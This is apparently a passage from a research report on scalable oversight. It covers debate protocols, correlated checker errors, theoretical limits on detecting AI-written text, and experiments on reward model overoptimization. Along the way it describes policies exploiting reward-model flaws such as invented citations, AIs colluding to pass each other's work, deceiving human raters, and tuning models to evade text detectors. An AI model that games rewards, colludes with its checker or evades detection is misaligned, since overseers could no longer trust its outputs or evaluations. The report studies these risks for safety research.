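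The household example shows that checking is often poor, but not that it is harder than producing, since a buyer who can't spot a bad compressor would do even worse at building a refrigerator. For safety tools, though, the comparison that matters is between the checker and a producer who gains from faults the checker misses. Shoppers and manufacturers are in roughly that position, so the example is more relevant than it first appears.

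Yudkowsky's version of the objection also holds when the producer conceals nothing. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they don't know. They could switch it on and feel the air, but Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that nobody can safely try out first, and Christiano's appeal to running the code doesn't help with those.

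Leike also qualifies his optimism. According to Transformer, he says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

### Interactive proofs and debate

A weak checker can verify some claims that have no short certificate by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power and a source of random numbers questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

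Suppose a friend tells a color-blind person that two balls have different colors. The color-blind person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colors differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore give the color-blind person strong evidence of a difference they can't see.

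Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, showed in 1990 that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE therefore includes both NP and co-NP.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei applied this line of work to AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their method, two AI models trained to win defend opposing answers in short statements, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

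A disagreement over a long calculation shows how debate can save the judge work. Say the calculation has 1,048,576 steps:

1. The first debater states the final result and the intermediate result at the halfway point.
2. The second debater says which half contains an error.
3. The first debater states the result halfway through that half, and the second again picks a side.
4. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

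If the final result is wrong, at least one half of the computation starts from a correct value and ends at a wrong one, so an honest second debater can always point to a faulty half. The judge checks one step instead of about a million. Irving and colleagues showed that, with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE through debate, but only questions in NP when it judges answers directly.

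The honest debater, however, needs to know the intermediate results, and for the hardest PSPACE problems the number of steps grows exponentially. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many, and the judge consults human judgment only a fixed number of times. These protocols cover a narrower range of questions, those that can be answered by a polynomial-length calculation with access to human judgment.

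Arguments in ordinary language have another weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with, say, 100 steps. At least one step is wrong, but finding it is too hard for either debater. The honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere. The judge can't reward that objection, because a dishonest debater could raise it against any sound argument that long. If only one step is wrong, checking one at random would find it 1% of the time.

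A later paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), changes the rules. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. This lets the estimator express doubt without finding the error. If it gives each of 100 independent claims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%. A prover that can't locate the error also can't identify which probability to challenge.

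The result guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities can't reverse the conclusion. A long chain in which every step has to hold is not stable, because raising the probability of each step in the example from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole chain holds from 37% to 90%. The result therefore does much less to prevent obfuscation in fragile arguments than in those with some redundancy.

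### From theorems to trained models

These results are stronger than most of the support for scalable oversight, the field that develops ways to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, observe that existing methods typically have empirical rather than formal guarantees and mostly deal with single answers rather than long sequences of actions. But debate's guarantees hold for idealized players, and trained models may differ from them in several ways.

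The basic debate theorem assumes a judge who is always right about the last small step. A person who misjudges only 1% of steps could judge most debates wrongly if the dishonest debater can steer toward those steps. The theorem also assumes that both debaters play optimally. Training adjusts a model until its score stops rising, and nobody has proved that this leads to optimal debating or that honest arguments win before debaters reach that point.

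Debate also requires each debater to try to win. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AIs could cooperate instead. For example, an AI producing a design might hide something in it that benefits the AI checking the design, in exchange for approval. Training rewards debaters for beating each other, but the theorems don't show that they will keep competing once deployed.

Finally, the question has to be precise. Wentworth gives the example of choosing a refrigerator. He can't write down a formal test of which one is best by his own long-term values, so even a flawless mathematical proof wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. Similarly, he argues that specifying in a formal language exactly what a contractor's program should do can take as much work as writing the program. Whether a model is safe to release is also hard to specify formally,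 which makes it closer to the refrigerator choice than to the Sudoku.

Even if all these assumptions held, the theorems would only establish which questions a weak judge can settle. They don't estimate how fast checkers or producers improve with more training compute, so they can't show that checking skill keeps up. One negative result comes closer to describing rates, since it proves an upper limit on any detector's accuracy that falls as AI-written text imitates human text better.

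### Ground truth and shared blind spots

Developers can validate a checker only where someone knows the right answers. Sandwiching, the experimental design that Bowman and colleagues use, creates such a situation. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end. The aim is to find methods trustworthy enough that the experts are no longer needed. Once a model outperforms every available expert at a task, researchers can't run the test on that task in this form. They have to assume that a method that worked below the experts' level also works above it.

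Yudkowsky doubts that human ratings can serve as ground truth. Human raters make systematic errors, and a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly learns the errors too. Training another model to get high ratings then rewards answers that exploit those errors. He adds that a model can get a high rating by deceiving the rater or by doing good work, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

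A checker can share the producer's errors, because developers often train both on much the same internet text and on ratings from similar people. If thousands of programming tutorials contain the same insecure pattern, the producer may copy it and the checker may accept it as normal. If the people who label the validation set learned from those tutorials, validation won't reveal the problem.

The effect can be calculated. If two checkers each miss a share m of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

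both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each checker misses 10% of faults (m = 10%) and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same fault in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, so the second checker adds much less protection than you would expect from its accuracy alone. The same formula applies when the first checker is the producer reviewing its own work.

Better models could make shared misses more common. Suppose a new generation halves each checker's miss rate, from 10% to 5%, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.2 to 0.6 because developers' data and methods have become more alike. The share of faults that both checkers miss then rises from 2.8% to 3.1%. These numbers are invented, and only experiments that measure how often AI judges make the same mistakes can show whether real models behave this way. But the example shows that two checkers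 can each improve while the pair misses more faults. Developers can reduce the overlap by building checkers from different data, or by using tests whose results don't depend on a model's or rater's judgment, such as whether an exploit runs.

### Compute and timing

Even a checking method that works in principle needs enough compute to run. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described the company's plan to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by mid-2027. OpenAI had committed 20% of "the compute secured so far" to the effort, which is a fixed amount rather than a lasting share. If a company's total compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Anthropic's 2023 forecast implied for the largest models, 20% of the initial stock would be 5% of the total after one year and about 1.3% after two. Such a pledge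 would be enough only if the compute needed for checking grew much more slowly than the company's total.

The volume of AI output also adds to the work of checking. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, writes that AI can generate a complete scientific paper in minutes, while each submission takes hours of reviewers' time. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that automated papers need automated verification. Automation removes the limit on reviewers' hours, but the result then depends on how good the automated checker is. The search can also still take a lot of compute. In the codebase example, a checker that examined every pair of functions would need four times the compute for a program twice as long.

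If verification has to evolve with the generator, as the Qwen team also concludes, developers incur this cost and face Gate's recovery delay again with every release.

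## The mathematical limit on telling machine output from human output

If people and a machine produce a certain text equally often, nothing in the text shows which of them wrote it, and a detector with ten times the compute can't do any better. In 2023, a group of computer scientists proved how much this limits any detector. Progress in AI can't help a safety tool exceed such a limit, so whether the shared-progress view holds depends on how low the limit is and whether better models lower it.

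### Total variation distance

The limit depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Total variation distance (TV) measures the gap between two sources on a scale from 0, where both produce each text with the same probability, to 1, where no text could come from both. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities for each possible text.

Suppose a detector sees only whether an essay contains the word "moreover", which appears in 30% of human essays and 50% of machine essays. There are two outcomes, so

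TV = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.3| + |0.5 − 0.7|) = 0.2

TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. Here that set is the essays containing "moreover". The detector's best strategy is to flag them all, which catches 50% of machine essays and wrongly flags 30% of human ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is wrong 40% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the general formula for the lowest possible error in that case, ½ × (1 − TV). Perfect detection therefore requires a TV of 1, which means that no person could write any of the texts the machine might produce.

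A detector that reads the whole essay has more evidence, and the total variation distance between machine and human output can only stay the same or rise as the detector reads more.

### The bound on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof is short:

1. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate is the machine's probability of producing a text in that set, and its false positive rate is the human probability. Since TV is the largest possible gap between the two, the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV.
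2. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. This curve has to stay on or below a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1.
3. The part of the unit square above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
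|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters most to a school. With a TV of 0.5, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays misses about half of the machine-written ones, even though its AUROC of 0.875 may sound respectable.

The bound is an upper limit, and the best detector for a particular pair of sources may score below it. In the "moreover" example, the bound is 0.68, while the best detector has an AUROC of 0.60. Sadasivan and colleagues also show that for any human distribution there is some machine distribution for which a detector reaches the bound exactly, so TV alone cannot give a tighter bound.

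The proof applies equally to a misuse classifier such as Gate, with dangerous and harmless requests as the two sources. A penetration tester and a thief may type the same request, and when they do, no classifier that sees only the request can tell them apart.

The inequality in step 1 also lets us use a detector's results to set a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 95% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, TV must be at least 0.94 for the kinds of text tested. But a detector's failure doesn't prove that TV is small, because a better detector may exist.

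### Many texts from one source

The low limits on detection accuracy apply to a single observation. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply that investigators often have more than one. For example, a moderator checking whether a Twitter account belongs to a bot can collect many of its posts and judge them together.

Suppose the "moreover" detector receives 100 independent essays, all written by people or all by the machine. About 30 would contain the word if people wrote them, and about 50 if the machine did. A rule that flags the batch when 40 or more essays contain the word is wrong about 2% of the time in either direction, compared with 40% for a single essay. If the rates were closer, say 50% for the machine and 40% for people, TV would be 0.1 and the same accuracy would take about 400 essays.

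Chakraborty and colleagues derive the general relation. Up to a constant factor, the number of texts needed is

n ≈ (1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − target AUROC))

A tenfold drop in TV therefore requires a hundred times as many texts. This rate applies to hard cases, and some differences are easier to find. If a phrase appears in 1% of machine texts and never in human ones, a sample of 300 machine texts has a 95% chance of containing it, although the formula with a TV of 0.01 gives an estimate in the tens of thousands.

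The researchers also trained a simple classifier on pairs of passages from the same source, and its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. In theory, a second independent passage should raise it only to about 81% if the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width. The rest of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps the larger training set that pairing creates.

Additional text helps a detector much less when the samples aren't independent. Sentences in one essay share an author, a topic and often a prompt, so the tenth sentence adds less evidence than the first. At the extreme, 100 reposts of one message provide no more evidence than the original. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their formula for the number of samples a detector needs to cover this case, adding terms that grow with the number of related passages on each topic and how strongly they are related.

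Mixed authorship also raises the number of texts needed for detection. A theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) replaces the total variation distance (TV) with (1 − α) × TV when a share α of the machine's text is human-like. Detection takes about four times as many texts when half of the machine's text is human-like, and about a hundred times as many when 90% is.

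Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A platform may have thousands of posts from a suspected bot, while a teacher usually has one essay.

### When the detector doesn't know the writer

Both results assume that human writing has one known distribution. But a mathematician, a novelist and a schoolchild in an exam don't write alike, and some people write rather like a machine. If a student uses "moreover" in half of her essays, for example, collecting 100 of them would only increase the detector's confidence that a machine wrote them.

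Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this means for a university that receives one essay per student and doesn't know how each student writes. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like the AI that their TV from it is at most 0.05. By the inequality in step 1, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must also flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays. Even if it never flags anyone else, its average false positive rate is at least

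0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%

or 750 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays. The inputs are illustrative, and Garland stresses that nobody has measured them directly.

The university could instead require a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student. If the student whose writing is closest to the AI's has a TV of 0.05 from it, the detector can then catch at most 6% of AI essays, no matter who submits them. This limit applies to everyone because the university doesn't know how each student writes. If it did, it could stop using text detection on the few whose writing resembles the AI's and still use it on everyone else.

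Chakraborty and colleagues are optimistic about detection because human writing is so diverse that it is hard to build a model that matches its whole range. But a detector can still fail an individual student if a model writes like her. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites earlier research in which human authors differed more from one another than each did from any language model. If that holds widely, quite a few people may write much like a model. Tests of detectors have had mixed results. Schnell cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers, and contrasts it with a study of detectors built for one standardized exam, which found no bias against non-native speakers.

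Garland also bounds the error for a whole group, such as students writing in a second language. The group's average false positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the total variation distance (TV) between the group's pooled writing and the AI's. That distance is hard to estimate. If a classifier tells the two apart with accuracy a, on equal numbers of each, then TV is at least 2a − 1. But showing that a group is at risk would require an upper limit on TV, which a classifier's poor results can't provide.

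A better text detector wouldn't remove this limit, which would exist even if AI models never improved again. Universities can instead collect more evidence, such as drafts or several supervised pieces by the same student. Schnell also suggests oral questioning, which changes the statistical problem much as an interactive proof does, because an examiner can choose each question to reveal a difference that the finished essay doesn't show.

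### Whether better models write more like people

The bound becomes a forecast only if we also assume that TV falls as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer two experiments in support. In one, they trained small networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) whose true probabilities they knew, and TV fell as the networks grew. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. Whole texts have too many possibilities to count, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. TV again fell as model size increased.

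We can infer little about modern chatbots from either experiment. Replacing thousands of tokens with five labels hides most differences, so the estimates capture only part of the real TV and can shrink even when the real TV doesn't. More importantly, the developers had trained these models only to imitate text, without the further training that modern chatbots receive.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) also bases a stronger claim on imitation, calling convergence on human text "the intended goal of LLM training". This fairly describes a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token, but even a base model's small errors add up over a long text. The paper relies on Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. D adds up over the tokens of a text. If it averages 0.01 per token, the inequality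 limits TV to about 0.1 for two tokens, but for 300 tokens the limit is 1.22, which is no constraint because TV cannot exceed 1.

Developers then train a base model further to make it useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to score well with a reward model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how this makes the answers people prefer far more likely than others, but people don't necessarily write the answers they prefer. A forum question about unclogging a drain gets jokes, typos and three-word replies along with the odd careful explanation. If 5% of human replies are careful and complete, and 95% of a chatbot's are, the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least 0.9. Giving careful, complete replies so often makes the chatbot more useful than the forum and also easy to recognize.

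Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects the quality and detectability of text from Llama-7B, a small open model. On an instruction-following task, an automatic judge preferred the base model's answers to a reference model's about 1% of the time, and the RLHF version's about 21% of the time. The RLHF version's answers were also easier to detect, with AUROC rising from 0.68 to 0.91 for one detector and from 0.59 to 0.81 for another. On question answering, AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84 for the first detector and barely changed for the second. The test used only 100 texts of each kind, and the human texts for the instruction task were answers to biomedical questions, so the detectors may partly have picked up differences in topic. RLHF also made the answers longer, which helps detectors.

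Other comparisons mostly agree that base models, which have no instruction training, write more like humans. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), they were almost always the hardest to tell from people. Classifiers still identified their texts with 75% to 85% accuracy, which implies a TV of at least 0.5 to 0.7 if the test had equal numbers of human and machine texts. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models also generally matched the style of human genres better. But further training doesn't always exaggerate a model's habits. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), it removed em dashes from Llama 3.1 8B entirely, while an OpenAI model used about 14 per 1,000 words.

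### What the theorem predicts

A model can therefore become more capable without writing more like a human, and the theorem doesn't predict when detection will fail. So far, the newest models haven't made it hopeless. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that frontier models prompted to judge a single text are about as accurate as specialized detectors, and that their accuracy shows no sign of levelling off. In this case, at least, the same progress has improved both the detectors and the models whose text they are meant to detect.

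A detector can also fail for reasons unrelated to the theorem. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a detector trained on rewrites by GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. For many other pairs of versions, detectors caught nearly everything at a 1% false positive rate, so TV was close to 1. GPT-5.4 may write differently from GPT-4 without writing more like a person. That would be a maintenance problem, which retraining may solve.

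The theorem is a more serious obstacle when someone wants to evade detection. A chatbot developer has little reason to reproduce human typos and dull answers, but someone running a propaganda account has a reason to, and can train a model to imitate a particular group of writers. As the imitation improves, the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text falls, which lowers the best possible performance of any detector that sees only the text. Watermarks would raise TV again, but only if the model adds them and they survive rewriting.

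## Experiments on reward models and the models they train

Every training run puts a reward model under the kind of pressure that a text detector faces only when somebody tries to evade it. With enough training, the policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Several groups have measured how overoptimization depends on the sizes of the reward model and the policy.

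### A gold model in place of human judgment

To observe overoptimization, researchers need to know the real quality of thousands of answers at many points in training, and it would be very expensive to have people judge them all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a substitute for the human judges. Their design, which later studies have adapted, has four steps:

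1. The researchers choose a large "gold" model and treat its verdicts as the truth.
2. They have the gold model compare pairs of answers, and train smaller reward models on the results.
3. They optimize a policy to score well with one of the smaller reward models.
4. They score the policy's answers with both models as the optimization proceeds.

If both scores rise, training is working. If the small model's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the small model's mistakes.

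The design makes the ground truth easy to look up, but only by defining it as the output of one model, the gold model. It can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the models trained on its outputs. It also leaves out any difference between those outputs and what people want, which Gao and colleagues consider its main limitation.

### The 2022 results

The gold model in the 2022 experiments had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers optimized against these reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

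They measured the amount of optimization as a distance, d, which is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4. The gold score followed one formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

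reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β, where the gold score is α² / 4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting value when d is 5. Halving β would double both the peak score and the d at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

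Larger reward models had a lower β, so policies could optimize against them for longer before quality fell. But β fell roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size reduced it by about the same amount. Size also didn't make up for too little data, since reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

More surprisingly, the gold scores of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance, although a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both policies. This held even when the reward model had only 12 million parameters, 1/500 as many as the larger policy.

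If that were true in general, developers could keep improving the policy without enlarging the reward model, which would strongly support the shared-progress view. But two policy sizes are far too few to show that it is. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

Overoptimization also occurs in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

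### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold score but couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 answers, and they recorded the highest average gold score reached with any amount of selection. The gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

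The theory behind this formula treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies, on average, at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Since M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, a reward model can do no better than identify the best of those. The policy's divergence from its starting point, K, sets a second limit of √(2K) standard deviations. Together they give

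gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

These limits imply that preference data becomes much less useful as a developer collects more of it. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), squaring the number of comparisons raises it by about 41%. A developer could achieve that increase by going from 600 comparisons to 360,000, but a second 41% increase would require about 130 billion. The amount of optimization the data can support also grows slowly, since each extra unit of K requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

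The theory leaves out most of what a reward model learns about one answer from similar answers, so the real limit may be less strict. But the formula fitted well even though the test prompts were new to the reward models. For the smallest reward model, a formula with log M instead of the square root of log M fitted almost as well. The experiment only selected or reweighted existing answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

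Comparisons of the current policy's answers may help more than additional comparisons of old answers. Gao and colleagues considered dividing training into k rounds and building a new reward model on the current policy's answers before each round. They calculated that if α and β stayed constant, the final gold score would rise by β × d × log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this, but the procedure resembles the refitting that kept probes working during training.

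### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Many newer reward models are AI judges that pick the better of two answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) is the most detailed study of how such judges scale.

Their gold judge was the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3. They trained it to predict which of two Reddit stories written for the same prompt had received more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its predictions on about 21,800 pairs of stories to train judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

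They built two kinds of judge at each size. Answer-only judges gave a verdict immediately and were trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching the gold judge's verdict.

The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. At each of about 460 training steps, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and online direct preference optimization made the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled new stories and used the gold judge's comparisons between them to give each version of the policy an Elo rating.

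On the fixed test, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Yet the answer-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of the eight settings where Raychev and colleagues compared both kinds:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only judge in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
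| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. But the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the particular comparisons used. Each result comes from a single training run, so a repeat run could differ by more than the intervals indicate.

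In one case of overoptimization, a 4-billion-parameter policy gained 163 Elo points between steps 320 and 460 according to the reasoning judge training it, but lost 301 according to the gold judge. Training a judge further could also make it worse at training policies. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time than it did after further training had raised its agreement to 82.3%.

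Larger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached peak ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719 when trained with answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, as the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion one (1507 against 1451).

Policy size also affected when ratings peaked. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked highest but earliest, near step 130, and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked near step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. These results are hard to compare with the 2022 finding that larger policies don't overoptimize sooner, which they seem to contradict. Gao and colleagues measured distance from the original policy, while Raychev and colleagues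 counted training steps, and one policy can move further per step than another. The newer study has no reliable distance measurements to show whether the findings conflict. Under answer-only judges of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak early, reaching its best rating at step 450.

Raychev and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the difference in their ranking to reasoning itself, because they compared two training methods at the same time as two kinds of verdict. They studied only creative writing, and all their main models belong to one family. The gold judge is itself an answer-only model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that have little to do with good writing. A different and much larger judge preferred the policies trained by answer-only judges in 42 of 80 pairs of stories, close to an even split.

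The stories themselves are another reason for doubt. When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's best version had the same opening line. Human readers would presumably penalize this more than the gold judge did. So the study is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test can fail to predict training results, but much weaker evidence that answer-only judges produce better writing.

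### Why accuracy on a fixed test doesn't settle the question

Results on fixed tests look much more favorable to the shared-progress view. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced a method called POLAR, which first trains a reward model to recognize whether two answers came from the same language model and then adjusts it with human rankings. In the first stage, the reward model's error on held-out data followed a power law for sizes from 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

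error = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. The fit was close, but a tenfold increase in size cuts this error by only about 9%.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found that reward models improved steadily with size. Its reasoning reward models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained from the same model family, averaged 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% on three benchmarks of human preferences. Larger models also gained more from the training. Size alone doesn't explain the higher scores, because in two older families of reward models tested in the paper, the larger model scored no better than the smaller one.

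A fixed test measures how often a reward model is wrong on answers that somebody else collected, but training pushes a policy toward the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a confident but invented citation, that makes a reward model give it the top score. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if the reward model picks the best of 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and with 5,000 answers the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning also makes the trick more common by rewarding it.

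Training also produces kinds of answers that the test doesn't contain. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in the data.

POLAR's results show that fixed tests can miss important differences between reward models. Its reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters scored about equally well on preference tests. But when Dou and colleagues used them to train Llama-3.1-8B, the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 52.7 with the smaller reward model and to 56.3 with the larger. Reward models they built without POLAR's first training stage remained competitive on preference tests but trained clearly worse policies. In both comparisons, the reward model that was larger or had more training produced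 the better policy. Scaling may therefore help reward models in ways that fixed tests don't detect, though it may also help less than those tests suggest.

### More compute for each verdict

Developers can also strengthen a reward model by giving it more compute per judgment instead of enlarging it. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy on their benchmarks rose with the limit. Raychev and colleagues took a majority vote over 5 or 16 judgments from the same reasoning judge, which improved accuracy only modestly. During policy training, they used a single judgment for each ordering of the two stories because extra judgments would have taken too much compute.

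*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes another design, which samples many possible scores for each answer and averages them. Averaging reduces random error, but if the reward model consistently overrates long answers, their average scores will also be too high. A policy trained on those scores can learn to exploit consistent errors, so averaging is likely to help more on a fixed test than in training.

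Judges that reason before giving a verdict also use more compute, and the evidence from training with them conflicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared policies trained by 1.7-billion-parameter judges with and without reasoning, using the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Policies trained by non-reasoning judges earned high scores from those judges, but their gold ratings collapsed. With reasoning judges, the gold ratings peaked higher and then fell less as training continued.

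That is roughly the opposite of what Raychev and colleagues found. The choice of gold judge may explain the difference, since gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model and theirs was not. Each gold judge may give higher scores to policies trained by judges of its own kind, reasoning or non-reasoning. The studies differ in other ways too, so human ratings of both sets of policies would be a better test than a third gold model.

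### How large a reward model must be

None of these experiments supports a fixed ratio between the sizes of a reward model and its policy. In 2022, a reward model held up no worse against a policy 500 times its size than against a smaller one. The 2026 judges kept improving policies that had outgrown them. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula in which each doubling of an answer-only judge's size adds about 136 Elo points to the policy's rating, and each doubling of the policy's size adds about 176. These figures summarize their own runs, and the researchers warn against using them as predictions.

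To apply the cost measure from earlier in the report, we would need to know how much larger the judge must be to prevent overoptimization as the policy grows. We can't learn this from the October study, because it varied policy size only with a 4-billion-parameter judge and judge size only with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Its formula also assumes that a larger judge adds the same number of points whatever the policy's size. Testing every combination of judge and policy sizes, with several runs of each and human ratings at the end, would give a much better answer.

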